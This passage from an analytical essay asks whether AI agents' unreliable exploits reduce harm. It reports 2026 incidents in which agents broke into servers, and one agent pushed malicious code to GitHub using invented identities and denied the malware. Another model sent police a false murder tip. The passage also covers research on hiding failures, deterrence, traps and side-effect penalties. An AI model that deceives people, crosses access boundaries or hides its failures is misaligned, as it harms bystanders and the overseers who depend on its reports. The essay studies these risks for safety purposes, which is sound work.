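Knowing that an exploit fails 99% of the time on the first try is almost no help in predicting the outcome of a hundred tries, because that depends on why it fails. Repetition works if the cause is chance, such as what happens to be in memory at that moment, but not if the cause is permanent.

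A long run of failures gives some indication of how likely each try is to succeed. The genetic algorithm that attacked a protected smart card made 7,868 measurements without a success. If the tries were independent, the chance of success per try was very probably below 0.04%, because 3/n is a standard upper limit at 95% confidence after n tries with no successes. That limit applies only to the same method on the same card, and a different method might succeed more often.

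Some of the ExploitGym tasks appear to have been fixed obstacles. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, over many tries. More tries at the intended solution would have been wasted, and the agents largely stopped making them and looked for other routes. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

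An obstacle that nobody can get past may protect one route while pushing a persistent optimizer towards less guarded ones. OpenAI found that the more reasoning agents were allowed to do on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. One would expect this if each agent tried the proper route first, ran out of ideas, and had plenty of time left.

Learning has the opposite effect from a fixed obstacle. The simplest kind is remembering what has already failed. Someone who guesses at random among 100 possible codes and forgets each guess needs 100 guesses on average. With a list of past guesses, they need about 50 on average and never more than 100. If each failure also provides a hint, progress is faster still. In the third row of the table, a tiny hint from each failure cuts the number of tries needed for even odds of success from 69 to 29. The halted smart cards provided hints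 of this kind.

The message board allowed many agents to learn from one agent's failure. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, which also began as an experiment. The two may be close legally, but one large practical difference is that the worm did not learn from its failed break-ins. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, many of them shared findings. When some agents crashed or ended their own runs during experiments, the others still got useful information from the results.

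Successes spread even faster. Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to return data it should have withheld. Another agent repeated this and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to join in. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours, more than 90% took part. Because the agents were mostly copies of one model, a method that worked for one was likely to work for the rest, even if the first success had been unlikely.

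The agents also wasted a lot of effort duplicating each other's work, and they sometimes came into conflict over shared tools. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, but they think the group reached several milestones that even a single long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached.

Defenders learn from failures too, which can make later tries less likely to succeed. A bank card, for example, locks automatically after three wrong PINs. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of alerting somebody who stops the whole series. The optimizer then has only a one-in-three chance of succeeding before it is stopped, even with unlimited tries. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, after its monitoring had connected many faint signals that would have meant little separately.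 The first alert at OpenAI had come sixteen days earlier, but the tries continued.

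## Costs to others when nothing breaks

Most of the failures described so far broke something or gave an optimizer access it could use later. The most reassuring evidence comes from attempts that did neither because a filter or a watchful person stopped them. The expected-harm formula assigned these clean failures zero harm. That is right for machines, but people may still have to stop the attempt, clean up after it, or find out whether it really failed. An attempt can also wrong people without damaging anything, by deceiving them or intruding on their property.

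### The AISI incident

The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

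| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions in the nine Mythos 5 runs belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and some agents reused accounts that another had left behind, so the runs are not independent cases.

In the most serious case, an agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used false identities to press for approval. The programmer Willison (2026), drawing on AISI's technical report, adds that the agent emailed both maintainers under invented names. When a user warned publicly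 that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. The agent also vouched for the code from a second account, and used the first account to thank the second for its independent check.

A maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs. AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left on the site and to warn the users the agent had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and began arranging an independent review by METR.

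AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier. A less careful maintainer might have let those attempts succeed.

In an earlier Anthropic test, which Willison also describes, no maintainer had to approve the code. A Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Automated scanners got the package removed after an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. At a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, the code sent credentials back to the model.

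Even in the AISI case, at least one failed attempt was a partial crossing. A member of the public who distrusted the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment built for handling dangerous code, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

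AISI is also unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but still seems to have taken the developers for part of the exercise. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the agent's behavior unsurprising. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*.

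### Work for the people who stop it

A failed attempt still made work for several people outside AISI. A maintainer reviewed and rejected the change, other users tested the code or warned about it, and GitHub helped with the clean-up. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists others whom AISI brought in, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the models' developers. AISI does not report how many hours this took. The total may have been modest, but the maintainers and users had not agreed to take part in a test.

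After other organizations reported intrusions by AI agents, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found activity that it attributes to OpenAI's agents. It described this activity in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (October 2026). The agents had edited wikis without seeking the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were tests on practice pages, which general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, potentially so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

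The agents also made millions of automated requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a search service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's public database. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. OpenAI has not verified that its agents contributed, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. If they did, this is a case where something broke.

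Only part of this burden came from failed attempts to cross a boundary. Most of the traffic came from agents reading the foundation's public material, and it would have loaded the servers just as heavily if no agent had touched Etherpad. The foundation gives no figure for the staff time it spent. It reports that bots had increased bandwidth use by 50% since 2024, but that figure dates from 2025 and covers all kinds of bots.

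Wikipedia's volunteers are the first to deal with unwanted edits, and the cleanup can last much longer than the editing. Business Today (2026) reports that a moderator on another wiki spent tens of hours deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had written, and was still cleaning up five weeks after the agents stopped.

### The cost of doubt

People who find signs of an attempt on their systems seldom know at first whether it failed, because a skilled intruder leaves few traces. They have to investigate either way. The Wikimedia Foundation found nothing compromised, but it was still concerned about how much effort it took to investigate the activity and identify who was responsible.

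An investigation that finds nothing reduces the doubt without removing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of attempts leave hidden access behind and that an investigation discovers such access 80% of the time. If the investigation finds nothing, the remaining chance of hidden access is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%.

A second investigation, equally good and independent of the first, would lower this chance from 0.2% to about 0.04%. A 0.2% chance may be acceptable for a public notepad. The owner of a server that holds medical records might rebuild it anyway, and would bear much of the cost of a successful attack even though the attempt had probably failed.

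Anthropic's searches of its own records give an idea of how much checking can be involved. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real systems. In August it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Those four were successful intrusions, but nearly all the effort went into checking runs in which nothing comparable had happened.

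Anthropic had transcripts of what its models did, but an outside organization usually has only the traces on its own systems and may not know to look for them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who do some of this searching and keep finding new sites that agents have used.

The company responsible for an incident may also be the one that decides it was harmless. Willison summarizes reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests in May 2026, in one case by guessing passwords. Google knew by July but did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company. The model was right to stop, and Google may well be correct about the harm. But without disclosure, other organizations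 could not judge the harm for themselves or check for similar activity.

### Deception and intrusion

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real, unsolved murder. The model's assignment was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit information. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, which claimed that the sender had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

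The fake murder tip that an Anthropic AI model sent to Philadelphia police went to spam and never reached investigators. According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and nine days later informed the police, who had not known about it. The police found no sign of a breach, but called the delay "unacceptable" and said their safeguards did not make the false tip any less serious. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it is hard to know whether another false tip would also be filtered out.

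Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups its examples into four categories. Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House on the cases involving US government websites and notified each agency.

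Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes individual cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation after the university's public tool returned an error. In another, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Two sources told *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them. Some of these actions achieved the model's goal, so they were not failures, but none is known to have broken anything.

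Whether such actions wrong anyone is partly a moral question. The police tip is a borderline case, because no investigator acted on it and Anthropic reads the transcript as Claude producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The AISI case is clearer, because the agent sent messages to real people under an invented identity. The maintainer's refusal limited the consequences of the deception but didn't undo it. People can also have good reason to object to an intrusion that damages nothing, such as a stranger reading their diary and putting it back exactly where it was.

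An attempt can also fail completely after the intrusion has happened. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that an OpenAI model uploaded a photograph from a user's task to the internet without permission, to use it in an external image search. The search failed and the model gained nothing, but the photograph had already left the user's control.

Deception does further harm if it becomes common. Tip lines and open-source software projects rely on contributions from strangers. As more of these contributions are faked, the people who receive them have to filter more strictly, and a filter strict enough to stop every invented tip will probably stop some true ones.

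### Are these costs large enough to matter?

A single attempt that breaks nothing usually does little harm to others. In the earlier invented example, 79% of attempts were clean failures. If each of these did 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per attempt would rise only from 15.5 to about 16.3.

The burden of dealing with failed attempts matters more for very brittle exploits. Suppose each failure breaks nothing but does 1 unit of harm because someone has to deal with it, and a success does 1,000 units of harm.

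| Success rate | Expected harm from success | Expected cost of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.999 | 1.999 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 1.0999 |

As in the earlier example with damaging failures, greater brittleness can't reduce the harm below a minimum, which here is about 1 unit per attempt. A million attempts would then do about a million units of harm even if none succeeded. In practice, most failed attempts do far less, since a server can reject a wrong password without anyone's help. The total therefore depends mainly on how many attempts require a person's attention.

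Nobody has a reliable estimate of that number for ordinary use. The known cases come mostly from tests, often with safeguards off, and from organizations that looked for incidents and disclosed them. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's July review found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000 because they count different things under different conditions. OpenAI warns against treating its disclosed incidents as a measure of frequency.

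Many more cases may exist. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, describes investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic into successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around restrictions. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, and some come from tests that deliberately provoke bad behavior. Clean failures and partial crossings are easy to miss, but publicity could also make the problem look larger than it is. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models.

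There is a good case that these burdens are minor compared with the benefit of finding faults early. AISI learned that its controls were inadequate without causing any known harm, and it is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard, a classifier that stops an agent's attempt to escape a test before the command runs and alerts a person. Without these early failures, a more capable model might have been the first to expose the same gaps. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been in place from the start.

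But people can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it. The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and AISI discovered its problem through general network monitoring after the agent had been active for days. Failures also often burden people who don't learn from them. AISI and the AI companies get better tests, while maintainers, volunteers and police officers do part of the work.

Much of the burden on others was also avoidable. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." An institute could learn many of the same lessons from a private copy of a site like GitHub, with its own staff acting as the maintainers, although this would be less realistic. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such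 behavior.

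## Whether the risk of failure deters an optimizer

Premise 4 of the reassuring argument is that an optimizer will seldom try what usually fails. If so, harm from failed attempts will be rare, however bad a single case may be. One sensible reason to accept this premise is that an optimizer that plans well weighs an action's possible gains against its possible losses. An action that risks a loss and is unlikely to succeed is usually not worth taking. For example, an intruder with a year of undetected access to a company's network has good reason not to run an exploit that will probably crash a server and bring in investigators.

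How far this argument reaches depends on what the optimizer counts as a loss.

### The deterrence condition

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the optimizer's gain if it does, and L the loss it counts if the attempt fails, both compared with not trying. An optimizer that maximizes its average result will try when

pG > (1 − p)L.

If the chance of success p is 1% and the gain G is 1, the expected gain is 0.01. If failure brings a loss of 0.02, the expected loss is 0.0198, which is enough to deter the optimizer. A loss of zero does not deter it, because a 1% chance of gaining something is better than no chance.

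The break-even loss is pG/(1 − p), or about 0.0101 in this example. For an exploit that works once in 1,000 tries, it is about 0.001, so a smaller loss is enough to deter a more brittle exploit. But deterrence still requires some loss, and L can be zero even when a failure does serious harm.

The main reason is that L leaves out harm to other people unless the optimizer's goal includes it. In the earlier invented example, failures did an average of 5.5 units of harm per attempt. If all of that harm falls on other people, L includes none of it for an optimizer whose only goal is a higher test score.

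A loss can also come too late to deter an optimizer. Leike remarks in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no threat can deter an agent that looks only one step ahead. An AI agent whose goal covers only its current task is similarly hard to deter with a loss that comes the following week.

Some failures have value to the optimizer. Suppose a failure loses the optimizer 0.02 but provides information worth 0.01. The net loss is 0.01, the right side falls to 0.0099, and the optimizer tries after all. The search that attacked smart cards even rewarded one kind of failure, scoring a halted card above a card that had ignored the attempt.

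Deterrence also depends on what the optimizer believes. If the PocketOS agent explained its actions accurately, it expected to lose nothing, because it thought the deletion would affect only the staging system.

### Tasks that cannot be solved as set

L also depends on how well the optimizer could do without the exploit. Suppose a task is worth 1 to an agent, its chance of completing the task properly is q, and a failed exploit costs it that chance. Compared with not trying, success gains it 1 − q and failure loses it q. The condition then simplifies to

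p > q.

An agent with a 50% chance of completing the task properly will not try an exploit with a 1% chance of working. If the task is impossible as set, the agent has no chance of completing it properly and so has nothing to lose, and any exploit that might work looks worth trying.

If training rewards only completed tasks, an agent scores zero whether it honestly reports that a task cannot be done or tries a trick that fails. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest report.

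Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents, many of them working on unintentionally impossible tasks, ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their tasks or end their runs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) also connects the Hugging Face break-in to impossible tasks. It recommends such tasks for testing agents, because any success an agent reports on one must come from an unintended shortcut.

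Agents often respond to a hopeless task less dramatically. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched sources of information. The agents typically hid their failure by guessing results, substituting a different source, or making up a file they were supposed to find. Instructions against this helped only a little. None of this behavior requires crossing a boundary, but it fits the condition, because an invented answer might be accepted and admitting failure would not complete the task.

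*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and not in the other. The best of 17 models handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. The average was 61% where the agent lacked the means to do the task, but 46% where acting would have had disproportionate consequences. A model could also fail a pair by being too cautious, but that was probably not the main problem. The tasks that all 17 models got right made up 36% of those that called for action and 9% of those that called for restraint.

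The best evidence for premise 4 comes from newer models. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repairs, each with a test that no correct repair could pass. An agent could get past the test by editing it, which its instructions forbade. In 150 runs without any claim of permission, no agent edited the test. In another 52 runs, agents received a forged message authorizing the edit, and they made it in three.

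These agents could not complete the task properly, yet they did not take the shortcut of editing the test. A low chance of success can't explain this, because editing a file is likely to work. More likely, the agents treated breaking an explicit rule as a loss, or treated stopping as an acceptable result. Their instructions offered several ways to stop or to ask a person for help. In some runs, the agents were also told about another agent that had edited the test and either faced no consequences or had the change reversed as a violation. Since no agent edited the test in either case, the experiment could not show whether the threat of punishment deters agents.

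The sample is also small for judging rare behavior. Seeing no edits in 150 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, and these runs were not independent because they shared seven tasks. In a test with tens of thousands of agents, like OpenAI's, a rate of 1% would mean hundreds of attempts.

### Traps and exploration

So far we have assumed that the optimizer can estimate p, G and L. In an unfamiliar environment it may have no estimates, and may need to try an action to learn its effects. Much of reinforcement learning theory treats this as safe by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define an ergodic environment as one in which an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo every mistake. They compare it to the surroundings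 parents try to create for a child, who may break an arm but not a neck.

The real world also contains traps, states from which an agent can't recover its earlier options. Leike gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, the first action leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the second leads to nothing forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, and its first choice is final. Whatever rule it uses to choose, there is a world in which it does badly. If it always takes the first action, it loses m units of reward over m steps in the second world. No learning method is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

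Theorists have therefore looked for weaker guarantees. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could generate, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible from wherever it has ended up shrinks to zero with probability 1. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, since nothing it could do would be any better.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that their agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring shrinks towards zero, but that doesn't mean it eventually stops. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will still explore infinitely often.

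The 2020 paper assumes that there is "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, it proves that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. One such event is the agent's own destruction.

1. Choose any course of action and a situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent follows that course in that situation only five times, ever.
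2. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the real one, except that a sixth try would bring maximal rewards forever. A computer program could generate this world too, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
3. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world, it passes up maximal rewards every time the situation recurs. Because there is no heaven in the real world, what it receives instead stays clearly below the maximum.
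4. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore make a sixth try, and by the same reasoning a seventh, and so on without end.
5. Now choose a course of action that has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving n tries is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls towards zero. The agent avoids destruction only if, at some point, such opportunities stop arising.

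Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that last position incapacitated. A person who had no way to endanger themselves would have lost most of their ordinary abilities, and the same would be true of an advanced agent in the real world.

The proof would work equally well if the event were a crossed boundary or a crash on somebody else's server instead of destruction. A low chance of success delays this kind of agent's success but does not deter it from trying, because it has to keep ruling out the possibility that the next try will succeed. Leike sums up the dilemma in a sentence he credits to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

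However, the theorem covers agents that are guaranteed to learn to do well in any computable environment, and deployed AI agents have no such guarantee. A similar result holds for agents that only have to do well on average over time, but no one can guarantee even that for a deployed system. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the event may take longer than the lifetime of any real agent.

An agent without the guarantee can decide that an action that is unlikely to succeed is no longer worth trying. Cohen and colleagues show this with a Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these as it learns, and maximizes its expected reward. It can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to this date never coming and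 25% to it having already arrived. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

At the start, one risky try followed by the best response to its result is worth at least 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore. Suppose it gets nothing from a risky try at step 100. The chance that the risky action will never pay has now risen to 102/103, or about 99%. Another try is worth at most

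(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46,

which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops. This is premise 4 at work. The agent gives up a certain reward each time it explores, and that loss is enough to deter it once success looks unlikely. If the safe action paid nothing, the agent would have no reason to stop.

Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent to stop in this way. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never tried it. But how cautious a Bayes-optimal agent is depends on its initial beliefs. Leike shows that some initial beliefs prevent it from ever exploring. Others could presumably make it explore recklessly.

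### Asking for help

An agent that has somebody to copy can learn about traps without falling into them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it would otherwise explore. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Since it starts with only a finite amount to learn, it hands over control less often over time, and its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

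Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7% of steps and did better than all three agents and the mentor.

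Mentee's guarantee covers reward but not safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behavior, but it may still fall into a trap while doing what it thinks it already understands. A mentor may also avoid some dangerous sequences of actions without recognizing the danger, because they are too complicated to try by accident. Such a mentor could not warn Mentee about them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for environments with traps and infinitely many states. The agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too different from those in which it has already seen the mentor act. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step and the rate of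 requests both approach zero.

This may take a very long time. If n numbers are needed to describe a situation, the limit on requests over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 requests when n is 1, but about 530,000 when n is 10. Most real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. This weakness is serious when an optimizer might cross a boundary, because an exploit uses something the designers overlooked, and the situation may look ordinary. For example, the PocketOS agent was doing a routine task when it found the token. Plaut and colleagues add that a mentor may not always be available.

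A simpler option is to let the agent quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) adds quitting to the actions available to an AI agent and tests 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios. It presents quitting as a practical first step that can keep an early mistake from leading to others.

Giving credit for quitting would also change when an agent is deterred. Suppose an agent on an impossible task gets a fraction r of the full reward for reporting that it is stuck, and loses this credit if it tries an exploit and fails. It will try the exploit only if the chance of success, p, is greater than r. A 2% credit would deter an exploit that works 1% of the time. It would also give the agent an incentive to abandon honest work, but only where its chance of success was below 2%.

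Brittleness helps here because a less reliable exploit can be deterred with a smaller credit for quitting. Deterring an exploit that works 30% of the time would take a credit of more than 30% of the full reward, which would make giving up attractive on many difficult tasks. But the credit deters the agent only if somebody notices failed attempts. Otherwise the agent can try the exploit first, fail, and still collect the credit.

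### Penalties for side effects

Designers could also add the missing losses to the agent's goal by penalizing forbidden actions during training. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalizing specific actions that a program can check for, such as running a destructive command. It warns against penalizing a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all, which the paper calls the inaction trap. *RLVP* also keeps the reward for completing the task, since a penalty on its own teaches the agent to do nothing useful.

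Such a penalty applies whether or not the attempt works, so in the original example a penalty above 0.01 would deter the agent. However, somebody has to write the check in advance, which is easy for a known destructive command but not for an exploit that uses a coupling nobody has thought of.

More general methods penalize changes to the world without listing them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes penalizing an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. The paper discusses how the choice of baseline affects the agent's behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause and has an incentive to stop other people from making them. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the agent may undo the useful results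 of its own work to return to that state.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) follows Krakovna's solution, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This comparison also misses some harm. If doing nothing means letting go of a car's steering wheel, the agent is not penalized for damage that the resulting crash would have caused anyway. "Follow the road" would be a better default for a car, but designers would need a different default for every kind of task.

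Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Designers give the agent a set of extra goals, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the adjusted reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

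with one natural choice for the scale on the bottom. R is the ordinary reward, a₀ is a default action such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on extra goal i afterwards. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

For example, suppose there are three extra goals, and the agent could achieve 10 on each after doing nothing. After some other action, it could achieve 10, 4 and 13. The changes add up to 9, and dividing by 30 gives 0.3. If λ is 1, the agent takes the action only if it brings more than 0.3 in extra reward. The increase from 10 to 13 counts as well as the decrease, so the agent is also penalized for gaining new abilities, such as those a stolen administrator password would normally provide.

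Each Qᵢ is an average over possible outcomes, so even a modest chance of breaking something the agent needs adds to the penalty. A brittle exploit has a small expected gain, so a small penalty can outweigh that gain.

The weakness that matters most here is whose options these methods protect. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. *Be Considerate* (2021) writes their bonus, in its simplest form, as

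β(1 − γ) Σᵢ F(i)Vᵢ(s′),

where F(i) is the weight on future task i, Vᵢ(s′) is how well the agent could do that task from its new state, γ is the weight on later rewards, and β sets the size of the bonus. Both V here and Q in Turner's method describe what the agent itself could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both methods therefore protect the agent's own options. If a failed exploit crashes a stranger's server, and none of the agent's extra goals or future tasks depends on that server, the agent pays nothing.

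That paper instead limits harm to the people affected and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. A strict limit has an advantage over a penalty because a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. If G were 1,000 instead of 1, even a 1% chance of success would outweigh a penalty of almost 10. The agent or its designers must still be able to recognize the harm.

Overman and Bayati list three other problems with Turner's method. The agent has to work out the best it could do on every extra goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often the agent will do harm. Their version replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple safety checks. It then adjusts λ after every step:

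λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the acceptable average harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 1% and η at 0.1, one step with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.099, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.001, so 99 harmless steps return λ to its earlier value. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the average rate of violations closely matched the target.

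The method learns only from observed harm, so it cannot react to damage to systems that nobody is watching. It also limits only the long-run average harm. This helps with frequent small violations but much less with traps, because a single irreversible loss counts for at most 1 and hardly changes the average over a long series of harmless steps.

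## When unreliability does protect

Unreliability is most reassuring when a catastrophe requires many steps that must all succeed. To cause an explosion at a plant, an intruder may have to enter the office network, reach the control network, take over the safety controllers and hide all this from the operators. Failure at any of these steps prevents the explosion.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan has six steps and each works half the time, independently of the others. The whole plan works once in 64 attempts on average. If the resulting catastrophe would do a million units of harm, it adds 15,625 units to the expected harm of an attempt. If each step instead works only a quarter of the time, the plan works once in 4,096 attempts, and the catastrophe adds only 244 units. Even if failures still do 5.5 units of harm per attempt, as in the earlier example, the lower reliability removes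 most of the expected harm, reducing the total from about 15,630 units to 250.

Let p be the chance that the whole plan works, H the harm if it does, and F the average harm per attempt from failures. If every attempt starts afresh, n attempts have a total expected harm of

n(pH + F).

Unreliability reduces only pH, the expected harm from success, so it is reassuring only if F, the harm from failed attempts, is also small. The number of attempts must also stay well below 1/p. If each attempt has a 1 in 4,096 chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 22% chance of causing the catastrophe.

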